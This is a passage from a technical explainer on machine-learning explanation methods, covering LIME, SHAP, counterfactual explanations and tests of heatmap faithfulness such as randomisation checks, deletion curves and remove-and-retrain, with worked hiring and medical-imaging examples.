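Experience adds 20 points when the test result is hidden and 40 when it is known, so no linear formula fits all four scores. A run that misses the second row gives experience 40 points and the test 10. A run that misses the third row gives experience 20 and the test 30, which reverses the order. With two features, a program can try every combination, but 30 features have more than a billion combinations, and a run of LIME usually tries a few thousand. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this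 uncertainty and warns users not to overlook it. More samples make the runs agree better but require more queries, and they do not show which width is right.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two other limits. LIME works by removing patches of a picture, so it cannot show that a classifier labels sepia photographs as "retro" because of their overall tint. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case, no linear formula will describe it well. LIME can measure how badly its formula fits the variations, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this error along with the explanation.

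LIME has helped researchers find faults in classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of new messages from the same collection. LIME's explanations highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57% of web pages about the same two subjects.

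In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a flawed classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. The test was easy because the students had all taken a machine-learning course, the snow was plainly visible, and everyone saw the same pictures twice.

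### Shapley values

LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced that judgement with a rule from game theory. Its method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution for dividing a joint gain among the players who contributed to it. The features are the players, and the gain is the difference between the score with all features known and the score with none known.

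For the applicant above, the gain is 90 − 40 = 50 points. The rule adds the features one at a time, records how much each one raises the score, and averages over all possible orders, of which there are two here.

| Order | Experience adds | Test result adds |
|---|---|---|
| Experience first | 60 − 40 = 20 | 90 − 60 = 30 |
| Test result first | 90 − 50 = 40 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

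Alone, experience adds 20 points and the test adds 10. The other 20 points of the 50-point gain appear only when the model has both features, and the averaging splits them equally. Experience therefore gets 30 points and the test 20, which add up to the full gain.

The general formula for the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, S runs through every set of features that does not contain i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when the model knows only those features. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the set. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, both shares are ½, as in the table. With three, a feature comes first in a third of the orders, last in a third, and after just one particular other feature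 in a sixth.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula gives additive contributions with three properties. The first is completeness. The second is that a missing feature contributes nothing. The third, consistency, is that a feature's contribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination.

Consistency is easy to violate, as an example in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows. One decision tree returns a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. A second tree adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. An older method follows a patient down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected score at its branch. Suppose the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms,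 this method gives the cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, where the cough matters more, because the second tree splits on the cough first. The Shapley value for the cough rises from 30 to 35.

When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 online workers to divide the 60-point increase in the first tree, the most common answer was an equal split, as in SHAP. People evidently find this convention natural, but that is weak evidence that an explanation of a complicated model will help them.

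### Avoiding the 2ⁿ combinations

Each feature can be known or unknown, so n features have 2ⁿ combinations, and the exact formula requires a score for every one. Ten features require 1,024 scores, which is manageable, but twenty require about a million. Each score is usually an average over many model runs, because the program tries several replacement values for the unknown features.

KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for any type of model, samples some of the combinations and fits a linear formula to their scores, as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. A combination in which k of the n features are known has the weight

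(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With ten features, a combination with one or nine known features has a weight of 0.1, while one with five has about a seventieth of that. Combinations with nearly everything hidden or nearly everything known count most, since they isolate the effect of single features. When k is 0 or n, the weight is infinite, which forces the formula to match those two scores exactly.

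In the hiring example, the formula therefore has to give 40 points with neither feature and 90 with both, so the two contributions must add up to 50. The scores with only one feature are 60 and 50. Contributions of 30 and 20, which are the Shapley values, fit these scores best overall, although they predict 70 and 60, each 10 points too high.

LIME's weights generally don't add up to the gain in score, because LIME approximates the model near this applicant rather than dividing up the whole gain from the starting score, as SHAP does. Suppose LIME uses all four combinations of known and hidden features, and cuts a combination's influence on the fit to a quarter for each feature it hides. Its best formula gives experience 36 points and the test 26. The formula predicts 89.2 for the applicant, close to the actual 90, but the contributions add up to 62 when the gain was 50. With neither feature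 known, it predicts 27 instead of 40.

Sampling still takes time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), Hwang, Lee and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit cases with ten features each.

For decision trees and sums of trees, which are often used on credit and hiring data, sampling is unnecessary. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes exact values by sending all the combinations down the tree together. At each split, a combination that includes the tested feature follows the applicant's actual value, while one that doesn't goes down both branches, weighted by the share of training examples that took each. The program records only what proportion of the combinations of each size reaches each leaf, which is enough to weight them correctly.

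For T trees with at most L leaves each, this reduces the work from an amount proportional to T × L × 2ⁿ to one proportional to T × L × D², where n is the number of features and D is the maximum depth of a tree. A hundred features have about 10³⁰ combinations, but Lundberg and colleagues could explain a model with that many features and 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds.

### What it means to remove a feature

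The Shapley formula can be used only after someone has defined v(S). Most models cannot return a score for an applicant with no test result, so the program has to fill in a value, usually from a sample of other people called the background data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this choice makes the uniqueness proof almost meaningless in practice. The proof shows that there is only one fair way to divide the scores, but different ways of obtaining those scores give very different results.

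The usual way to fill in the missing values is to copy them from randomly chosen people, regardless of the applicant's other features. *RelShap* (2026) notes that standard KernelSHAP does this and so breaks the links between features. For example, a hiring model may have to score a 22-year-old with 25 years of experience. No such person was in its training data, so the score may be arbitrary, but it is still included in the average.

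The alternative is to copy values only from people who resemble the applicant in the known features. This conditional replacement avoids creating impossible people but, according to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), it changes the question. Suppose a model gives two points per year of experience and ignores age, and age and experience rise in perfect step among applicants. For an applicant with ten years of experience, when the average is six, random replacement gives experience 8 points and age 0. With conditional replacement, each gets 4, because experience can be worked out from age. Sarpong and Commey observe that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent.

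Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a serious fault for a method to credit a feature the model doesn't use. In their model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction, yet conditional replacement gave them non-zero values. An auditor who saw a non-zero value for sex in a hiring model might wrongly conclude that the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend measuring against a single chosen baseline, which gives unused features a value of zero and has its own uniqueness proof.

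Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between random and conditional replacement depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict loan defaults, then replaced each applicant's top-ranked features with the average values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the ranking from random replacement, because the ranking from conditional replacement also included features that the model didn't use. A rejected applicant therefore needs the ranking from random replacement. Conditional replacement worked better for a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response. In simulated data where 40 of 1,000 genes were relevant, it found more of the relevant genes, because a model often uses only one gene from a correlated group.

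The auditor's case is harder because both rankings are useful. Random replacement can show whether the model takes sex as an input, while conditional replacement can show whether the score carries information about sex through other features, such as a career break. Chen and colleagues mention the conditional method as a way to find hidden bias, but add that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for sex. An employer or regulator needs to know which calculation produced the chart.

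The background sample also makes SHAP vary from run to run. In one striking case, Hwang and colleagues explained the same credit refusal twice with the same model. In the first run, the top three reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In the second, they were savings, checking account status and credit history. The researchers repeated KernelSHAP five times with 100 randomly chosen background people, a common number in the software's tutorials. In a large credit data set, the most important feature differed between two runs on the same case 43% of the time for one type of neural network. In two smaller data sets, the top feature stayed the same in 96% to 97% of runs.

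The contributions usually changed only slightly between runs, but a small change is enough to reorder top features with values of 0.051, 0.050 and 0.049. That matters little to a developer studying thousands of cases, but a rejected borrower may receive only the top three. The list could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident. Replacing the random background sample with a fixed summary of the data made the runs agree better, but the lists often differed from those computed with the full data. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the results of several runs. They could not fully separate the effect of the background sample from that of KernelSHAP's random choice of feature combinations, so their figures include both effects.

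### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation, such as telling a borrower that another $200 of income would have been enough for approval, doesn't require dividing responsibility for the score among the inputs. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this kind of explanation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, partly in response to European data protection law. They wanted an explanation that a person could use without understanding the model.

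To find such a statement, a program searches for a changed input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the new score f(x′) is from the desired score y′, and the second how far x′ is from the person's actual data x. The program raises λ step by step, which penalizes missing the desired score more heavily, until the new score is close enough. Wachter and colleagues used the kind of optimizer that trains neural networks, which requires gradients. A program that can only query the model can search by trial and error instead.

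Suppose the employer invites everyone who scores at least 29 under the formula 2 × years of experience + 3 × test result. The applicant who scored 23 could get the missing 6 points from three more years of experience or two more points on the test. Which change is smaller depends on how the distance function d compares years with test points.

Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on it, and add up the results. If this deviation is 3 years for experience and 1 point for the test, three more years have a distance of 1 and two more test points a distance of 2. The program would therefore recommend three more years of work, although the applicant might be able to retake the test next month. If it squared the scaled changes before adding them, it would recommend 2.4 more years and 0.4 more test points.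 Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared sum because it tends to change few features, which makes the advice easier to follow.

So an applicant can receive several correct answers, and the mathematically closest one may be the least useful. Starting the search from different random points often finds several answers, and Wachter and colleagues suggest offering a varied selection. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) discuss a rejected applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. They argue that such advice gives people real options only if people can act on it and it suits their different circumstances, including the time and money each suggestion would take.

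Some counterfactuals require impossible changes. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance test. When they used a poor measure of distance between inputs, the program produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another. With a better measure, the result for a Black student with a test score of 28 was that the prediction would have been average with a score of 33.5 "and you were 'white'". The student can't use that advice, but it is strong evidence that the model's prediction depended on race. A program that blocks changes to race would give more practical advice but hide this evidence. Even when changes to race are allowed, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

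The method also changes features as if they were independent. An applicant who gains three years of experience will be three years older, which may cancel part of the improvement in score if the model penalizes age. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification because an accurate model of how features affect each other is difficult to build and explain. The advice can also become useless if the employer changes the model or the cut-off before the applicant tries again.

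Counterfactuals are much less helpful for medical images. The smallest change that switches a classifier's output from "pneumonia" to "healthy" may be a pattern across the whole picture that is too faint for any radiologist to see. Researchers call such patterns adversarial perturbations and use them to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues think counterfactuals for images will need a reliable way to restrict the search to realistic pictures.

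Counterfactuals are also poor at revealing mistakes in the data. If software misread ten years of experience as one, an applicant who is told that an internship would have changed the result has no reason to suspect the error. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own changes on the model. An applicant who enters the correct ten years and gets the same refusal learns that fixing the error would not change the decision, which the program's own suggestion would not have revealed.

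## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

An edge detector is a program that marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no training data and no classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with heatmaps for an image classifier and found that some looked strikingly similar. Given a photograph of a bird, an edge detector outlines the bird, so its output can look like a sensible explanation of why a classifier answered "bird". When a heatmap also outlines the bird, a viewer can't tell by looking whether it reflects how the classifier reached its answer or only what is in the photograph.

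Researchers can't look up which pixels a network relied on, so they test explanations by experiment. They replace the network's weights, hide the highlighted pixels, or train a network on a task where they know which part of the image it has to use.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, propose a scorecard for explanations in such devices in *Evaluating Explainability* (2026). The scorecard separates faithfulness from plausibility, usefulness for the clinician's task, and consistency, which means that similar images get similar heatmaps. The researchers tested two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms. The heatmaps shifted noticeably when the X-ray dose changed or the image was rotated, although the lesion detector's accuracy stayed stable. One of their example rotations, 50 degrees, is a large change, but a different dose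 is realistic. Sarpong and Commey add that a model's builder can also manipulate explanations with almost no effect on the predictions.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

The randomisation check compares a trained network's heatmaps with those the same network produces after random numbers replace its weights. The randomised network has no information about pneumonia, so if both networks produce similar heatmaps for "pneumonia", the trained network's heatmap cannot be showing what it learned.

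Adebayo and colleagues randomised a large photograph classifier in 17 stages, from the output back towards the pixels. One measure they used to compare heatmaps was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. In a second check, they trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a heatmap of a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

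Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed the weight check because its maps hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, the combined map that had helped online workers pick out the right object, also failed.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately. This happens because the method multiplies something like a gradient by each pixel's distance from the baseline. A row of four pixels with a black baseline shows the effect.

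| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Random gradients, first draw | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Product | 0 | 4.5 | −1.6 | 0 |
| Random gradients, second draw | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Product | 0 | −5.4 | 6.4 | 0 |

Both products highlight the two bright pixels, even though the gradients are random. The two pictures would look similar if the software drew only the size of each value, but using different colours for positive and negative values would show that the signs had flipped.

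A saliency map can also outline an object when the convolutional network is untrained and its weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues worked out why for a network with a single layer that slides one small filter over the image. The filter responds the same way at every position in a flat area, so all the pixels there get the same gradient. At an edge, the responses vary with position, so the gradients do too, and the edge shows up in the map.

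### Is the randomisation check fair?

A trained and an untrained network can produce similar maps that are both correct. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) points out that an image from the standard collection of handwritten digits contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and an untrained one has little else to respond to. The maps then look alike because of the task, so their similarity doesn't show whether the method works.

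They trained a network to recognise whether the lower half of a digit was missing, a task that draws on a different part of the image. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network. Their evidence is only example maps for two methods, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. They still think a useful explanation must respond to the model, but they argue that the check, done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it doesn't help anyone choose between methods.

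Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to scoring explanation methods by how much their output changes when the model's weights are randomized. A method that produced new random noise each time would score very well, because two samples of random noise have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of why gradient maps score well.

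Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same after randomisation. Randomisation usually starts at the output and leaves the early layers intact at first. If those early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the later layers can make the score depend on it, and a faithful map will show the lake as dark before and after. Some networks, including ResNet, also have connections that carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful explanation need not have changed much.

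They then compared the randomisation check with a test on the images. For each of 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-rated patches with blurred copies and recorded how far the score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than plain or integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation check. Five of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP, which gave them a stake in this result. The researchers concede that blurring patches is an imperfect test. They advise using randomisation as a yes-or-no check on whether the map responds to the weights, and not to rank the methods that pass.

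In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the check in two ways. The first was to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the static. Gradient methods then did worse, as Binder and colleagues had predicted. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so static explains a small part of the differences.

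The second repair drops the comparison of two maps. It measures how disordered a map is, using the entropy ξ of its values, and calculates how much the disorder grows once every layer is random:

q = (ξ(random network) − ξ(trained network)) / ξ(trained network)

A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 gives q = 0.25. A faithful method should score above zero, because a random network has no orderly behaviour to explain. Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on four combinations of network and data, and none was consistently best.

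Results for images may not hold for other data either. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found that the conclusions did not carry over directly to text.

The check is still useful for screening explanation methods. In 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied it to maps that summarise a network's internal activations without using the gradient of any class score. Those maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the final layers, so they cannot explain why the network chose one class over another. Eigen-CAM, one of the two methods in the mammogram study by Lago and colleagues, produces maps of this kind.

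### Deleting and restoring pixels

The deletion test checks a heatmap against the trained network. A program removes pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and records the network's score as it goes. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall early. Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised this test and summarised each score curve by the area under it.

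| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, heatmap A | 90 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Score, heatmap B | 90 | 80 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 57.5 |

Heatmap A is better by this measure. Insertion instead starts from an empty image and restores the most important pixels first, so a better heatmap makes the model's score rise faster and gives a larger area under the curve.

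Neither test needs a doctor's opinion or an outline of the lesion. If a model detects collapsed lungs from the chest drain, a heatmap that highlights the drain will score well on both tests, even though it looks absurd. That is an advantage over tests that compare heatmaps with what people expect to see.

An X-ray with a blacked-out region resembles nothing in the training data, so the score may fall because the network lost its evidence or because the image is unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a standard network that labelled 76.68% of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new network on photographs with the same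 kind of damage, and it reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the first network could not use it because it had never seen such pictures.

### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues built their test, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, on this finding. It has four steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image in the training and test sets.
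2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower it is, the better the heatmaps found the useful pixels.

A test on artificial data showed why the model should be retrained after features are removed. Only 4 of the 16 features mattered, and the test used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed in that order, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features had been removed.

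The full experiment covered 18 ways of computing heatmaps on three photograph collections, with five training runs for each setting. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels at random, and no better than an edge filter. SmoothGrad, which averages 15 maps, was no improvement. Two related methods did far better than random choice. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, measures how much they vary between the noisy copies. A pixel whose gradient swings between 9 and −9 gets about zero from ordinary SmoothGrad but a high value from the other two.

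On a collection of bird photographs, the best results came from applying these two techniques to guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomisation check, so the two tests do not measure the same thing.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the heatmaps explain, and that the same information may be present in several places. In the collapsed-lung example, a faithful heatmap marks the drain. After the program has erased every drain, a new network may learn to recognise the collapsed lung itself and stay just as accurate. The faithful heatmap would then fail ROAR. The test comes closer to measuring how useful the pixels are for the task than to measuring whether one particular model used them.

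The shape of the removed area also matters. An early hint of this came in 2021, when *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* reported that smoothing its maps brought their result up to that of two methods with naturally smooth maps.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, extended for a 2026 workshop), Song, Cha and Seo show that the shape of the removed area can greatly affect accuracy. They removed half of each photograph in a collection of bird images without using a heatmap. The retrained network was right on 71% of test images when they removed scattered pixels, but on only 28% when they removed a single rectangle at a random position. Neighbouring pixels look alike, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not one large hole.

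Blurring a heatmap should therefore improve its result, because it gathers the removed pixels into compact areas. Song and colleagues tested this in 81 comparisons across three image collections, and a standard blur improved the average result in 76. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it doesn't use the model. Song and colleagues also describe an extreme case with two pixels, where only the first determines the correct label. A map that always ranks the first pixel highest, whatever the model does, gets a perfect result even though it contains no information about the model.

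Smoothness also predicted the results of unblurred maps, accounting for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods within each collection and removal level. This may partly explain why VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad succeeded, since Hooker and colleagues had noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

Rong and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that the shape of the removed area can reveal the answer, as when removing the highlighted pixels leaves a bird's silhouette. Their revised test, ROAD, changes how the program fills in the removed pixels to reduce such side effects. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps still improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons, so the revision did not fix that problem. They recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to any ROAR or ROAD result and not ranking methods by the result alone.

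### The same heatmaps, four verdicts

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a September 2026 study of breast MRI, shows how much the result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the removed parts of the image. The researchers trained a vision transformer on 792 scans to classify them as "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant". They then tested the heatmaps on 116 other scans, removing image patches in steps of 5%.

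They removed patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch with an extreme black, an extreme white, or the darkest value in that image. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the patch inside the transformer instead of painting over it, so no other part of the network receives information from it. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. "Random" means they removed patches in random order.

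| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in image | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beat random removal by only 0.009, and the margins of error overlapped. A developer who had run only this version could reasonably have concluded that none of the heatmaps was worth showing. With attention masking, the gap grew to 0.176. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random in the first column and clearly better in the last. Black patches are probably so extreme that they lower the model's confidence wherever they are placed.

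Which method scored best also depended on how the test was run. With attention masking, Grad-CAM tied at 0.336 with gradient attention rollout, which weights attention by its gradient for the chosen class. Rollout was ahead over the first 30% of the patches, the ones a clinician would notice in a heatmap, and Grad-CAM was ahead on insertion.

Testers must also choose which methods to compare. Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each class, which plain attention cannot do, and it scored 0.336, easily beating last-layer attention at 0.407 (lower is better). When the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all three classes to make the comparison fairer, its score worsened to 0.475, behind last-layer attention. They infer that part of Grad-CAM's advantage comes from explaining a specific class. However, the averaged version also treats negative gradients differently from ordinary Grad-CAM,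 so the comparison changes two things at once.

The model was right on only 57% of the test scans. A heatmap should be as faithful to a poor model as to a good one, but the study covers only one task and one network, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* had already found plain attention rollout far ahead of Grad-CAM on a different transformer, whereas in this study rollout was behind, at 0.413. Attention masking also works only on transformers and requires access to the model's internals.

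Most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in malignant cases, but their results with attention masking ranged from 0.336 to 0.447. A radiologist comparing those heatmaps by eye would have had little reason to prefer one over another.

Other recent studies combine several tests. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues report deletion and insertion tests, the heatmap's position relative to the tumour, and randomisation checks together, because a method can do well on deletion, insertion and position while depending very little on the trained weights. They left out two older measures, based on how often and how far the score drops, because other researchers had found a flaw in both.

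### Planting a cue and looking for it

Researchers can design a task so that they know which part of the input a model must use to do well. Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs side by side, one from a first group of objects, such as an espresso, and one from a second, such as a baboon. The correct label depended only on the photograph from the first group, which could be on either side. A network trained on these pairs was right about 77% of the time, which it could achieve only by using the relevant half. For this network, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the espresso but not the baboon. For an untrained network, they highlighted both halves.

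This shows that the methods can find a cue, but the researchers already knew what to look for. A developer searching for an unknown shortcut has a harder task. The students in the LIME experiment with wolves and huskies had to notice a false cue themselves, but snow was easy to spot. When a heatmap highlights a corner of an X-ray, somebody still has to work out whether the model responded to a hospital's marker, the edge of the film or the patient's shoulder.

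Attribution methods may be worse at detecting the effect of removing evidence than of adding it. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) edited short sentences by adding a phrase with a clear sentiment or deleting the one emotional word. They then checked whether attribution methods could identify which internal features of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the methods scored 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. If the same holds for medical images, which nobody has shown, a heatmap would reveal a model's reaction to a drain better than its reaction to the absence of one.

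### When methods disagree about the same case

Two methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem. In their comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, cited by Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

For example, if one method ranks an applicant's features, from most to least important, as experience, test result, degree and postcode, and another ranks them as test result, degree, experience and postcode, the rank correlation is 0.4. Both methods rank postcode last, but an applicant who asks for the main reason will get the answer "experience" with one method and "test result" with the other.

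Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Experience counted for 8 points when the baseline was an applicant with none and −4 when it was the average applicant, and both figures were correct. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to such choices, including the baseline, how a method fills in missing features and the range of variations it tries. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes an attribution also states these choices. Some disagreement would remain, because mathematical results show that no method can have every desirable property at once.

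Agreement between explanation methods is weaker evidence than it appears, because methods that share assumptions can make the same mistakes. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on 116 internal features of GPT-2 Small. SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method ranked the features similarly, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The researchers then strengthened each feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. SHAP and integrated gradients each had a correlation of only 0.28 with the size of these effects, and neither reliably predicted their direction.

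The low figure may overstate the problem. The attributions explained a small separate classifier that the researchers had trained to read sentiment from the features, while the interventions measured the language model's own output. If the classifier relied on different features than the language model did, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier would have correlated poorly with the measured effects.

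## What feature scores cannot establish

Suppose hiring software attributes 20 points of an applicant's score to four years of experience, compared with someone who has none. Even if that attribution is computed exactly, it does not establish whether a fifth year would raise the score.

### Would another year help?

Here are three models that use only experience.

| | Score at 0 years | Score at 4 years | Score at 5 years | Attribution for 4 years |
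|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Model B | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Model C | 0 | 20 | 12 | 20 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score at four years minus the score at the baseline, so the model's behavior beyond four years doesn't affect it. Anyone who sees only the number 20 has to give the same answer for all three models, and that answer will be wrong for at least one of them.

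Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a general theorem in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and that it is linear, meaning that the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model comes from a class, such as neural networks, that is rich enough to contain differently bent curves like those in the table.

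The theorem applies to any rule for reading attributions, such as "a positive value means that more of this feature would raise the score". How good a rule is depends on two rates, the share of real rises it detects and the share of other cases in which it correctly answers no. Someone who ignores the attributions and says yes at random 70% of the time gets rates of 70% and 30%, which add up to 100%. Under the theorem's assumptions, no rule can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class. In the table, the rule above detects the rise in model A but wrongly answers yes for B and C, so its rates are 100% and 0%.

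Adding more features does not solve this problem. If a model adds up one curve for each feature, integrated gradients and SHAP score each feature by the difference between its curve's value for the applicant and its value at the baseline. The curve for experience can therefore rise or fall after four years without changing any score. This is still true when the baseline is the average applicant, because a change to the curve near this applicant can be offset elsewhere so that the average stays the same.

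This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, not that most trained models are misleading. A model fitted to real applicants may well have smoother curves than model C. But in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, common methods also often performed close to random guessing.

The theorem does not apply to every model or method. If the employer's model is known to be linear, 20 points for four years means 5 points for every year, including the next one. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which is not a complete method. The gradient gives the direction of the model's response to a very small change, but a year may be too large a change for this to hold, and in a decision tree the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

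The simplest way is to enter five years of experience and read the new score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* recommends this approach more generally, with the user's question defined exactly and the model then queried repeatedly. The paper finds that direct queries can beat much more elaborate attribution methods at tasks such as identifying features a model should not rely on and advising people how to get a different decision. Direct queries require access to the model. The user also has to settle what the question means, for example whether the applicant's age should also go up by a year.

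### A feature that only removes noise

The brightest colours in a heatmap may not mark the signs of illness, even when the model is always right and the attribution is exact. Radiologists may be misled if they read the heatmap as a map of disease.

Suppose a feature x₁ measures the brightness of a patch of lung. Its value is a signal (+1 in ill patients, −1 in healthy ones) plus noise from the exposure of the image. A second feature, x₂, measures an area outside the lung and contains only the same noise. The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and leaves the signal.

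| Patient | Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, bright image | +1 | +3 | 4 | 3 | +1 | +4 | −3 |
| Healthy, bright image | −1 | +3 | 2 | 3 | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| Ill, dark image | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Healthy, dark image | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

The contributions use a baseline of zero. On its own, x₂ can't help with diagnosis because it has the same value in ill and healthy patients. Yet for the ill patient with the dark image, all the positive evidence appears outside the lung, and the diseased patch seems to count against illness.

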